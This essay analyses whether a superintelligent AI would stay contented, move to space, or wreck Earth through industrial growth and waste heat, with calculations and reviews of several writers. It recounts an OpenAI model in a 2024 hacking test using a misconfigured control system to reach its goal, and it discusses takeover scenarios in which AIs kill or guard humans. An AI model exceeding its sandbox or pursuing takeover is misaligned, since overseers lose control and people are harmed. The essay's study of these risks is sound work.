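Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for an AI with limited ambitions. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some startup would carry on. On this argument, Earth would be spared only if every superintelligence were easygoing.

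He also thinks training on hard problems teaches AIs to try hard. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that took a hacking test in 2024. It was supposed to break into a program and find hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with a command that printed the text.

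This is good evidence that training can make an AI persistent, but much weaker evidence that the AI will always seek more, because o1's task was over once it had the text. An AI can put enormous effort into a limited task. Stockfish, a chess engine that Yudkowsky also mentions, competes for every pawn but calculates nothing beyond the board. Yudkowsky answers that a goal covering everything the AI knows about is simpler than one with added limits on place, period and amount of effort, so training is more likely to produce a goal without those limits. That may be right, but he offers no experiment to support it.

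The commercial argument is stronger, and it doesn't depend on what goes on inside any one AI. But it assumes companies can keep building new AIs after the easygoing one appears. If that superintelligence already held power, it could choose to stop them.

It is also unclear whether the AI would stay easygoing, since even a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. Developers could penalize an AI in training for doing more than a task required, but Yudkowsky and Soares predict in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this would be a superficial fix, which the AI would lose as it grew more capable and changed itself. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the same site, they add that a lazy AI would not object to removing its own laziness if that took little effort.

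Yudkowsky's other worry, that at least one of an AI's many wants will have no limit, also applies to a proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests that developers give AIs the things they want that are easy to provide, such as a guaranteed high score for each task, unless developers catch the AIs undermining human control. An AI that already gets what it wants has less to gain from a takeover. But if 90 percent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 percent is a desire for power, then once the first part is satisfied, nearly everything the AI does will be motivated by the desire for power. The proposal is also not meant for AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. And it may make AIs try less hard, which would tempt developers to withhold the rewards, much as Yudkowsky's commercial argument predicts.

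### Noah Smith's contented AI

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks a superintelligence might remove its own desire for more resources. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, from December 2025, he grants that nobody can really know what such a mind would want, but explains why he isn't very afraid that it will destroy humanity. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* quotes his central argument. Economists usually assume *local nonsatiation*, which means that whatever goods a consumer has, they would prefer some slightly different bundle. An AI that can rewrite its own utility function could give itself a *bliss point*, a state that no change would improve, and it would then have no use for endless energy or land.

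Smith sees people moving in this direction already. As societies grow richer, he writes, their consumption of goods levels off and they spend more on services. He suggests letting fairly smart AIs alter their own goals, so that they can turn into a "harmless stoner" instead of pursuing things in the outside world. (He would also develop space, to reduce competition with people.)

He is right that nonsatiation is an assumption. But the AI will still have its old goals when it decides whether to rewrite itself. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee that a blissful version of itself will make fewer of them, which is a reason not to make the change. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that drops a goal has not failed at any goal it still has, so rationality alone does not require it to keep its goals. If so, the AI is free to choose bliss, but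 the argument doesn't give it a reason to.

If the AI does choose bliss, its goal is fully satisfied, but it is indifferent to Earth and still needs power. If it wants the bliss to last, it also has something to defend. The company that built it has a product that does no work, as with the AI in the woods. The human trend is also weak evidence, because human bodies and homes limit how much food and furniture people want, while an AI that wants computation may have no comparable limit.

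### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow raises a more fundamental challenge by asking how much anyone can predict about a superintelligence without knowing what it wants. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires he draws at random. Every way the world could turn out gets a score, with no outcome favoured in advance, and knowing one outcome's score doesn't help predict any other's. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected score.

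An agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so such desires do not in general lead it to gather resources. If it wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stockpiling anything would delay the milk.

Gallow does find that Sia tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, options that keep more choices open, and options that preserve her present desires. The last bias counts against Smith. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she chooses *a*. Two of the three possible outcomes require keeping her desires. If her scores for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

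Gallow shows that the bias towards open choices can work quite differently from the desire for power it resembles. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she gets the same choice again. She will tend to play roulette because it leads to more possible futures. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

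Gallow's result and the 2016 theorem are compatible because they concern different agents. Sia's random scores cover what happens to Earth along with everything else, so she is practically never indifferent to it. She may prefer the world in which she strips the planet or the one in which she doesn't, and if those are her only two options, the chance that she strips it is one half. Gallow is right that this doesn't show that catastrophe is the default, but a one-half chance of it would not be reassuring.

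The random draw also assumes that Sia's scores for similar worlds are unrelated. She might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An AI with any recognizable goal would score those two worlds almost the same, and over a wide range it would probably prefer more paperclips to fewer. Such an agent has a use for resources that Sia often lacks. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, to test what follows from Bostrom's view that intelligence and desires are independent. He thinks that to learn how dangerous a superintelligence would be, we should study which desires AI systems are likely to acquire, if any.

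## AIs that move to space

An AI could want endless resources and still not want to fight people over Earth. Several writers expect AIs to move into space because it suits machines better, and to leave most or all of the planet to people. They disagree about what would keep AIs and humans apart.

### Five forecasts of a separation

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this idea in his 1999 book *Robot*. He imagined Earth as a home for people who live on taxes from fully automated companies, while machines that want to grow without limit do so in space. His version relies on human law to keep those machines off Earth, so it works only as long as they obey that law.

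The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, relies on the attraction of space itself. In 2016 he told a London audience that by 2050 there would be "trillions of self-replicating robot factories on the asteroid belt", according to Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*. AI would spread through the galaxy a few million years later. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports the reasoning he gave the following year. AIs will notice that most resources lie outside Earth's "thin film of biosphere", and they will expand in a way that humans cannot follow. By then he expected them to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, because they could travel by radio. (Radio needs a receiver at the other end, so something slower has to make each trip first.)

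Schmidhuber still holds this view in outline. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking* (2026) describes a lecture he gave in Croatia in May 2026, in which he said that AI dominates the digital world but has not yet conquered the physical one. He expects robots that learn by trial and error to come next, followed by machines that build improved versions of themselves. Schlak (2026) connects the two in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, explaining that once robots can operate the tools that only people can operate now, they can build more robots.

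His date for the asteroid belt would require fast growth. One self-copying factory needs about 40 doublings to become a trillion, so if the first started work in 2030, the number would have to double every six months to reach a trillion by 2050. The belt would supply enough metal, since a trillion factories of 1,000 tonnes each would use less than a thousandth of its mass. Nobody has yet built the first factory, which is the hard part.

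The appeal of the asteroid belt also doesn't explain why people on Earth would be safe. Schmidhuber argues separately that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life, and that they will find other AIs more interesting than anything on Earth, according to a summary of an interview with him on VoiceRank. This may be true of some AIs, but an indifferent AI would not want to protect life, and a curious one could interfere with humanity while studying it.

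In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the chatbot Claude, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi expects AIs to compete with people for sunlit land, which can hold solar panels or crops, and he thinks people would lose. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet. He reasons from competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. In 1934 the biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out.

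Bardi suggests that people could keep the land where solar panels work poorly, much as grass grows above the treeline. Trees shade out grass wherever both grow well, but high on a mountain it is too cold for trees, so grass can grow there. Solar panels do best in deserts and badly in rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for panels and decent for people. Panels also need minerals, which are limited, so AIs would put panels where sunlight is strongest, in deserts and above all in space.

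The comparison is weaker than it looks, because trees can't live above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in Ireland still works but produces less. Bardi's line holds only while panels are scarce, and he expects AIs to find more minerals on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids. A Dyson swarm would also sit between the Sun and Earth, so people would again be shaded like grass under trees.

Even if Bardi is right, the AIs would not leave Earth alone. They would keep some land near the equator and mine whatever people have left in the ground. Without minerals, people might have to go back to farming, in smaller numbers. Bardi suggests one practical reason for AIs to look after the planet. Living cells may make some organic compounds better than any factory in space could, so the AIs would want a stable climate. In a closing section that he calls highly speculative, he also expects them to be merciful.

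The LessWrong user mkualquiera gives the economic version in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. As capital and computing power flow towards AIs, mkualquiera argues, their economy becomes too fast and too strange for people to take part in, and the two economies stop trading. The AIs move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean or asteroids, where they pursue things that people have no use for, such as "hyperwaffles", a term the essay deliberately leaves undefined. People return to crafts, care work and farming, until it seems to them that superintelligence never happened. Forcing AIs to stay in the human economy, mkualquiera warns, would cause the competition people fear.

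But two economies can stop trading and still need the same inputs. Hyperwaffles presumably take energy and matter to make, and as one reader pointed out, people's higher wants have required enormous amounts of farming and strip mining. Another reader could imagine an AI blotting out the Sun for a year or ten to get more computing power before learning to do without Earth. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous, with no guarantee that people would survive it, and that it would be best not to build a superintelligence at all. So the essay describes a stable arrangement that people might enjoy if they lived long enough to reach it.

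In a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Noah Smith proposes developing space faster to reduce the competition between humans and AIs for scarce resources, since space is much less hostile to robots and computers than to people. This could help with AIs that obey the law and compare prices, because cheap room in orbit would give them less reason to compete for farmland. It would do little about a maximizer that is indifferent to people, which would try to use both orbit and farmland. People would also find it much harder to inspect or switch off machines in a place where humans can't live, a drawback that the passage doesn't mention.

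### What space offers a machine

There is a good physical case for moving to space, because solar panels receive more sunlight there. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel in space receives about 1,360 watts per square metre. By Bardi's figures, the best sites on the ground average about 200 after night, clouds and other losses, so the advantage of space is roughly sevenfold. The advantage is smaller in some orbits, since a satellite 500 kilometres up can spend more than a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. Orbits that follow the line between day and night avoid most of this shadow.

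Machines in space also don't have to withstand rain, dust or wind. Because they don't have to hold up their own weight, they can be very large and thin. They don't corrode in high orbits, although a few hundred kilometres up there is enough oxygen to wear away some exposed materials.

Cooling is often listed as an advantage of space, because it is cold, and as a disadvantage, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A machine in a vacuum can shed heat only by radiating it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of

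P = 2εσAT⁴

where P is the power in watts, A the panel's area, T its temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), σ a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good one. At 60 °C, 150 kilowatts of computing needs about 120 square metres of radiator, ignoring any heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth. That is a lot to launch, but space has room for as many radiators as anybody can build, whereas heat from industry on Earth eventually warms the planet.

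Launch is the most obvious obstacle, but the energy it takes would be surprisingly small for a superintelligence. Lifting a kilogram to an orbit 500 kilometres up takes at least 34 million joules. A satellite that generates 50 watts for each kilogram of its mass would produce that much in about eight days. Even if the rocket wasted nine-tenths of the energy in its fuel, the satellite would need less than three months to generate as much energy as the fuel contained. Most of the money people spend on a launch goes on rockets and labour, which an AI with robot factories could supply for itself.

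The lack of industry in space is harder to overcome. An AI running a data centre on Earth can buy chips and pumps and hire electricians, but on an asteroid it would have only what it brought or could make. A 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center models how to start a self-sustaining robot industry on the Moon. In the model, this could take as little as 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, after which the robots would make what they need and spread to the asteroids. No one has tried it, and the model could be badly wrong if it leaves out even one essential part, such as a good chip factory.

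Radiation in space damages electronics, and nobody is there to replace broken parts. Bardi thinks spare components and shielding can solve the radiation problem. Human engineers could plausibly do this, and a superintelligence would be more likely to succeed. All these obstacles affect when AIs could move their industry off Earth, but none looks permanent.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun testing AI chips in orbit. The start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia AI chip into orbit in November 2025, and Google launched a prototype satellite for its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). Google's satellite is the size of a refrigerator (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*) and carries four of the chips that the company uses for AI on the ground. The mission will measure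 how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the company's description of the project as a "first step" towards a civilization that can use the Sun's full power. In June SpaceX showed a design for its first such satellite, AI1, which would run on 150 kilowatts and radiate its heat into space, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026).

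The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, in November. The satellites will be 70 to 75 metres in size and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, thought computing in orbit might begin by 2027, but Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) says the first satellites are due by 2033.

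Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon told the FCC that SpaceX's constellation would take "centuries" to build and was more an ambition than a plan. Amazon is building a rival satellite network, so it has reasons to be pessimistic, but the required launch rate is daunting. Launching a million satellites in ten years means 274 a day. If each lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit means replacing nearly 550 a day.

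Costs are equally uncertain. When Google announced Suncatcher in 2025, its researchers estimated that launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, from well over $1,000. At that price, launching and running a data centre in orbit would cost roughly as much per kilowatt as the energy for one on the ground. Tech Times called the economics of SpaceX's design unproven.

If each of the million satellites drew 150 kilowatts, together they would use 150 billion watts. That is about three times the average power used by all the world's data centres in 2024, but less than one percent of humanity's present energy use. It is also about a millionth of the sunlight that strikes Earth, so it would be a very small first step towards using the Sun's full power.

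So far, computing in orbit is adding to computing on the ground rather than replacing it. Google has four test chips on its satellite and large data centres full of the same kind of chip on Earth. SpaceX's satellites would send their results to customers on the ground. If some construction does move to orbit, part of the reason will be growing opposition to data centres on Earth, which Maxwell connects with the interest in orbit. Companies have to take that opposition seriously because neighbours can sue them and governments can refuse permits. An AI that had taken over would not need a permit, so the companies' behaviour is evidence that space is becoming useful to machines, but very little evidence about whether AIs would leave the ground to people.

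### Going to space without leaving Earth

An AI can expand into space and keep Earth too. In the *Transcript* of a podcast session, the host asks Yudkowsky why an AI wouldn't just blast off and leave people alone. Yudkowsky answers that it could if it wanted to, but that an AI without that wish gets a slightly earlier start on the universe if it burns all the readily available energy on Earth's surface on its way out.

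The head start is small, but it has some value to an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a day's delay would lose the AI roughly a hundredth of a galaxy, or around a billion stars if the galaxy is the size of the Milky Way. An indifferent AI seems unlikely to give up that many stars to leave one planet's fuel unused.

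Growth gives the AI a reason to put off using Earth. Suppose its machines double in number every six months in space but only every year on Earth, where night and weather slow them down. Any machine it sends to Earth could have multiplied faster in space, so it should send none. This is a better argument than any based on Earth's small size, but it holds only while space has room for more doubling. Starting from the NASA paper's 12 tonnes of equipment, about 57 doublings would reach the mass of the asteroid belt.

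| Time to double | From one factory to a trillion | From 12 tonnes to the mass of the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 years | 14 years |
| 6 months | 20 years | 29 years |
| 1 year | 40 years | 57 years |
| 5 years | 200 years | 287 years |

At Schmidhuber's pace, people would have about 30 years. The AI could move on to the planets and their moons, but each doubling uses as much material as all the earlier ones together, so even a thousand times more matter would last only ten more doublings, or five years. After that, the speed of its ships limits how fast it can expand, and machines that stay in the Solar System have little material left to use except Earth.

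In the discussion under *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, the author says that Earth only has to be slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time". That is correct, but the delay alone would not make Earth safe. Earth's strong gravity, which Bardi also mentions as a deterrent, would add little difficulty. Lifting a kilogram completely clear of Earth takes about 63 million joules. As part of a collector producing 50 watts per kilogram, the same kilogram could generate that much energy in about two weeks.

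The argument about delay is also wrong to assume that the AI starts in space, because it would start on Earth. The asteroid belt contains far more metal than Australia, but mining companies dig in Australia because they can get machines there and sell the ore. An AI's first robots, rockets and chip factories would be on Earth for the same reason, and it might do a lot of damage before it could operate anywhere else.

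### The people left behind

If the AI went to space, it would leave behind people who had just shown that they could build a superintelligence, and the next one they built might rival it. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares therefore expects the AI to take people apart before it leaves. Otherwise it would have to either watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building another, despite their efforts to evade surveillance, or design everything it owns to withstand whatever they made.

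The migration view has a particular problem here, because an AI that leaves Earth leaves behind people who have the laboratories and engineers to build another. The essay on separation accepts that the first AI would have to step in if people tried to build another one to serve them. It expresses the hope that the two sides would agree in advance not to interfere with each other. One reader concluded that the AI would leave people alone only if they never built another superintelligence, which would mean doing without any AI that could improve itself into one.

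Carl Shulman, who has long researched the risks of advanced AI, replied to Soares that guarding people would take very few resources. He wrote that an AI civilization could assign several superintelligent "AI police" to each person, and that running them would not take much energy compared with what human bodies use. The police could also help run people's homes and control the technology around them. The AIs would not need to invent anything special for this, because they would already be using the same secure machines everywhere else.

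His estimate holds up. If each person's guards use a kilowatt, ten times as much as a human body, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts, or a fiftieth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. Giving each person's guards the full 150 kilowatts of an AI1 satellite would take about three trillionths. Christiano reached a similar conclusion in the same discussion: even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

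Shulman's answer counts against the idea that the threat from people would give an AI a strong reason to kill them. If an AI had any use for living humans, or cared about them at all, the effort of guarding them would hardly matter. But an AI with no such reason to keep people alive would compare the effort of killing them with the effort of guarding them for as long as they existed. Soares had already explained in the discussion that his post was only about this second kind of AI, and his argument still holds for it.

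The answer also depends on the AI's resources. An AI whose only power came from a million AI1 satellites would have 150 billion watts, and guards using a kilowatt per person would need more than fifty times that. It could avoid most of this power use by seizing the few factories that make advanced chips, since people can't build a rival without them. Christiano, too, thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, although a very powerful one would gain almost nothing by it. So people would be in most danger from this motive early on, before the AI had enough resources to guard them easily.

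Shulman's guards would also have to stay on Earth and keep control of its technology. People might live comfortably under them for a very long time, but the AI would not have moved away.

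## An AI economy that grows on Earth first

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that rapid industrial growth could ruin Earth's climate as a by-product, and that he finds this threat more important and more plausible than the one from a Dyson swarm. After a takeover, the AI would already control the factories, mines and power plants that people had built on Earth. It could make the planet unlivable just by building more of them, and guarding people from attack would not protect them from the heat these produce.

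### Why the nearest resources come first

As long as an industry has room to grow, its size after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is its size at the start and T is the time it takes to double. The mass of the asteroid belt does not appear in this formula. It sets the point at which growth must stop, but before then only the starting size and the doubling time matter.

Industry on Earth starts out much larger than industry in space would. The human economy runs on about 19 trillion watts. The 12 tonnes of starter equipment in the NASA study of lunar industry would supply 600 kilowatts if they generated 50 watts per kilogram. That supply would have to double 25 times to match the human economy's, which would take twelve and a half years at one doubling every six months.

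An AI could send a bigger first shipment. With 12 million tonnes instead of 12, it would skip 20 of those doublings and save ten years. But nobody has the rockets to launch that much, and the AI would have to build them on Earth. So even an AI that wanted only to expand into space would have a reason to grow industry on Earth first, because each doubling of that industry would also double what it could launch.

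The 19 trillion watts overstate the head start, since much of that energy heats homes and moves cars. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) makes the same point about the American economy, which has too many services and too little heavy industry to copy itself quickly. Machinery is about 1 percent of output today, but would be 17 percent in the mix that lets the economy grow fastest. Binder expects the shift to take several years.

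To find the fastest possible growth, Binder uses government tables that record how much steel, electricity and machinery each industry buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that all output is reinvested, then calculates how quickly the whole stock of machines could reproduce itself. Robots add little to the cost, since a $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Growth is limited mainly by buildings and machinery. With today's production methods and wartime working hours, and with allowances for building delays and poorer ores, the economy doubles every 1.2 years. If people consume a moderate part of the output, it doubles every 2.2 years.

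Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates about one doubling a year for fully automated factories using present technology. Both estimates assume that AI can do every job in the economy, including the physical ones, which no AI can do yet. Binder says that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. They may be right about the coming decades, but a superintelligence could presumably automate everything and would invent better methods than ours. One doubling a year is therefore a cautious estimate for such an AI, and one every three years is slow.

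### How much energy living things hold

The nearest fuel is the biosphere. Published figures roughly support Soares's claim that the life on a square metre of ground holds ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of it in plants. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases about 19 million joules per kilogram when it burns, so the world's plants hold about 1.7 × 10²² joules. Nearly all of them grow on land, which covers 149 million square kilometres, so they hold about 115 million joules per square metre of land. A day's sunlight on the ground averages about 16 million. The ratio is therefore about seven on average, though it is far higher in a rainforest and close to zero in a desert.

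Soares's ratio doesn't hold for the planet as a whole, because oceans cover most of it and contain only about 1 percent of its living matter. All life on Earth, including microbes deep underground, contains about 2.1 × 10²² joules of energy. Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in 33 hours, rather than the ten days the ratio would suggest, and the Sun emits it in about 55 millionths of a second.

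The value of this fuel to an AI depends on when the AI burns it. The biosphere could power the present human economy for 35 years, or for almost five years if energy use doubled every year. It would give an AI that already collects all the sunlight falling on Earth a head start of 33 hours. At Ord's rate of three lost galaxies a year, that head start would gain the AI about a billion stars. An AI that already has the whole Sun would gain about half a star.

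Coal, oil and gas are also better fuels than biomass. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) lists resources of about 640,000 exajoules, thirty times the energy in all living things, and coal lies in thick seams that machines can dig out. An indifferent AI could burn the forests as well, as Soares would point out, but it would probably clear them for the land before it needed them for fuel.

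Besides fossil fuels, Earth has deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in the oceans could release about 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, or as much as the Sun gives off in half a day. That would last 25 billion years at humanity's present rate of energy use, and would still last 34 years if use doubled every year. An AI with working fusion reactors would therefore have plenty of fuel on Earth, and the heat from using it would become a problem before the fuel ran out.

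### The waste heat limit

Nearly all the energy that industry uses, whether in motors or computer chips, turns into heat. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance in a form that simplifies to

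absorbed sunlight + waste heat = C × T⁴

Here T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, and C is a constant that allows for Earth's area and its greenhouse effect. Without waste heat, the temperature is T₀, about 288 K (15 °C). Dividing the balance with waste heat by the balance without it removes C:

(T / T₀)⁴ = 1 + q

where q is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The warming is therefore

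T − T₀ = T₀ × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

Suppose that the waste heat equals 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, so q is 0.01. The fourth root of 1.01 is about 1.0025, and 0.0025 × 288 gives a warming of about 0.7 K. (Using 255 K, the temperature Earth appears to have from space, gives 0.6 K.)

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and 1 percent of that is 65 times what humanity uses now. An economy that starts at today's size reaches 1 percent in six doublings, since 2⁶ is 64. Reaching 10 percent takes another 3.3 doublings, and 100 percent another 3.3 after that.

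The table includes three danger points from Balbi and Lingam. Rapid warming of 6 K might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 K, large parts of the planet would be too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42 K, Earth could start to lose its water, because a hot, wet atmosphere lets water vapour rise high enough to escape into space.

| Waste heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks | Doublings from present energy use | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every three years |
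|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 K | 6.0 | 6 | 18 |
| 8.6% | 6 K | 9.1 | 9 | 27 |
| 10% | 7 K | 9.3 | 9 | 28 |
| 18% | 12 K | 10.2 | 10 | 31 |
| 72% | 42 K | 12.2 | 12 | 37 |
| 100% | 54 K | 12.7 | 13 | 38 |

Most of the damage comes in the last few doublings. Today's waste heat hardly affects the climate, because it averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, against 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. If waste heat doubled every year, it would nearly match the current effect of those gases after six years. It would pass the first danger point three years later, and the second about a year after that.

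The formula is crude and probably underestimates warming because it leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. When Balbi and Lingam applied the formula to a forecast for the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 K, while a detailed climate simulation had given 0.44 to 0.54 K. But the upper layer of the oceans takes a few years to warm, so an economy that doubled every year would reach each temperature perhaps a year or two later than the table shows.

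Balbi and Lingam calculate that a civilization whose energy use grows by about 1 percent a year makes its planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. The table gives a similar figure. At 1 percent a year, energy use doubles every 70 years, so the 12.2 doublings needed for 42 K of warming take about 850 years. An AI economy would go through the same doublings much faster. Errors in the other inputs matter little, because an industry that released half as much heat could double only once more before causing the same warming.

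Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, according to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their paper. People would die before then, as the post notes. The equations start Earth at 255 K, which ignores the greenhouse effect, and starting from the real 288 K shortens the time to 62 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also apply the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all human energy use from the beginning, although AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. That makes their date too early as a forecast for the present economy, though not for one that AIs already run. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if industry moved to space.

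Solar panels on the ground would cause much less warming, because they use sunlight Earth mostly absorbs already. They add heat only by being darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add at most about 30 percent as much heat as fusion or coal for the same power. Even if such panels covered the whole planet and absorbed everything Earth now reflects, the formula gives 27 K of warming. The true figure would be lower, because clouds reflect most of that light before it reaches the panels.

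But the panels take up land. In good locations, panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity produce about 40 watts per square metre. Matching humanity's present energy use would take an area a little smaller than Spain. After six doublings the panels would cover an area the size of Africa, and after just over eight, all the land on Earth. An AI that used solar panels to avoid the heat problem would leave people without farmland about a year before the heat from fusion would have reached the first danger point.

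### Whether heat would drive industry off Earth in time

Balbi and Lingam see three possible futures for a civilization whose energy use keeps growing. It can carry on until it destroys itself, stop growing, or move its energy use into space. They leave open whether the move would come before the damage.

Machines can stand more heat than people can, so the heat itself would not force an AI to leave Earth in time to save people. A power plant can turn at most the fraction 1 − T_C/T_H of its heat into useful work, where T_H is the temperature of its hot side and T_C that of its surroundings. Global warming of 42 K would kill nearly everyone, but it would lower this limit only from 64 percent to 59 percent for a plant with a hot side at 800 K. The AI might get into serious difficulty once the surface reached the boiling point of water, about 3.3 doublings after 12 K of warming. With yearly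 doublings, the AI would have a pressing reason to move its industry off Earth only about three years after warming reached 12 K, which would be too late to save people.

The AI could easily leave earlier. Once its waste heat reached 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, it would be using 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. If it spent a tenth of this on rockets that wasted nine-tenths of their energy, it could launch about six billion tonnes a year fast enough to escape Earth. If that cargo became solar collectors producing 50 watts per kilogram, each year's launches would add a quarter as much power as the AI was using on Earth. So the AI could stop expanding on Earth after six doublings and continue in space, leaving people with less than a degree of extra warming.

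Balbi and Lingam also mention the option of shading the planet. To cancel waste heat equal to 10 percent of absorbed sunlight, the AI would have to block 10 percent of the sunlight. The temperature would stay the same, but crops would get less light. The shade would have to grow with the industry, and once the waste heat equalled all the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, the planet would be completely dark.

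An indifferent AI might also move into space early because machines could by then multiply faster there, but people would be lucky if that happened before the ninth doubling.

### What a delay would cost

If the AI instead has some reason to keep Earth livable, doing so would mainly delay its expansion. Christiano guesses that sparing the human habitat would slow the AI by "more like a month than a year", and he thinks the views common at MIRI would imply hours or days. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly guesses that the delay from keeping people alive would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He also puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity after a takeover at about one in four.

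Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt gives a calculation, but Binder's growth rates allow a rough test. Restraint might start with not burning coal, since Binder expects that burning enough to fuel this growth would be catastrophic for the climate. If fossil fuels become harder to extract, as seems likely, an economy that depends on them doubles about every 1.2 years, and one that runs on nuclear power about every 1.4 years. Over the six doublings to 1 percent waste heat, the nuclear economy falls a little over a year behind, which is a longer delay than either Christiano or Greenblatt expects. But Binder assumes today's technology, and the delay shrinks along with the doubling time. If a superintelligence's factories doubled every month and the choice of fuel slowed them by the same proportion, the delay would be about a month.

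Moving to space can also cause a delay. If the move leaves the AI with half the industry it would otherwise have had, the AI falls behind by one doubling time, which is a year for an economy that doubles every year. In that economy, a one-month delay means losing only about 6 percent of its industry. A month therefore looks optimistic for an AI with factories roughly like ours, and reasonable for one with much better factories.

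Ord's figures for how fast the reachable universe shrinks convert the delay into galaxies. (He rounds them, so the last two columns don't match exactly.)

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 trillionth | 0.02 |
| 1 month | 17 trillionths | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | 15 |

Greenblatt's estimate that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources therefore holds even if the delay is several times longer than he expects. But the table also shows that how long an AI could wait depends heavily on how much it cares about humanity. It could wait five years if it were willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity's sake, but less than two days if it would give up only a trillionth, in which case even Christiano's figure of a month would be too long.

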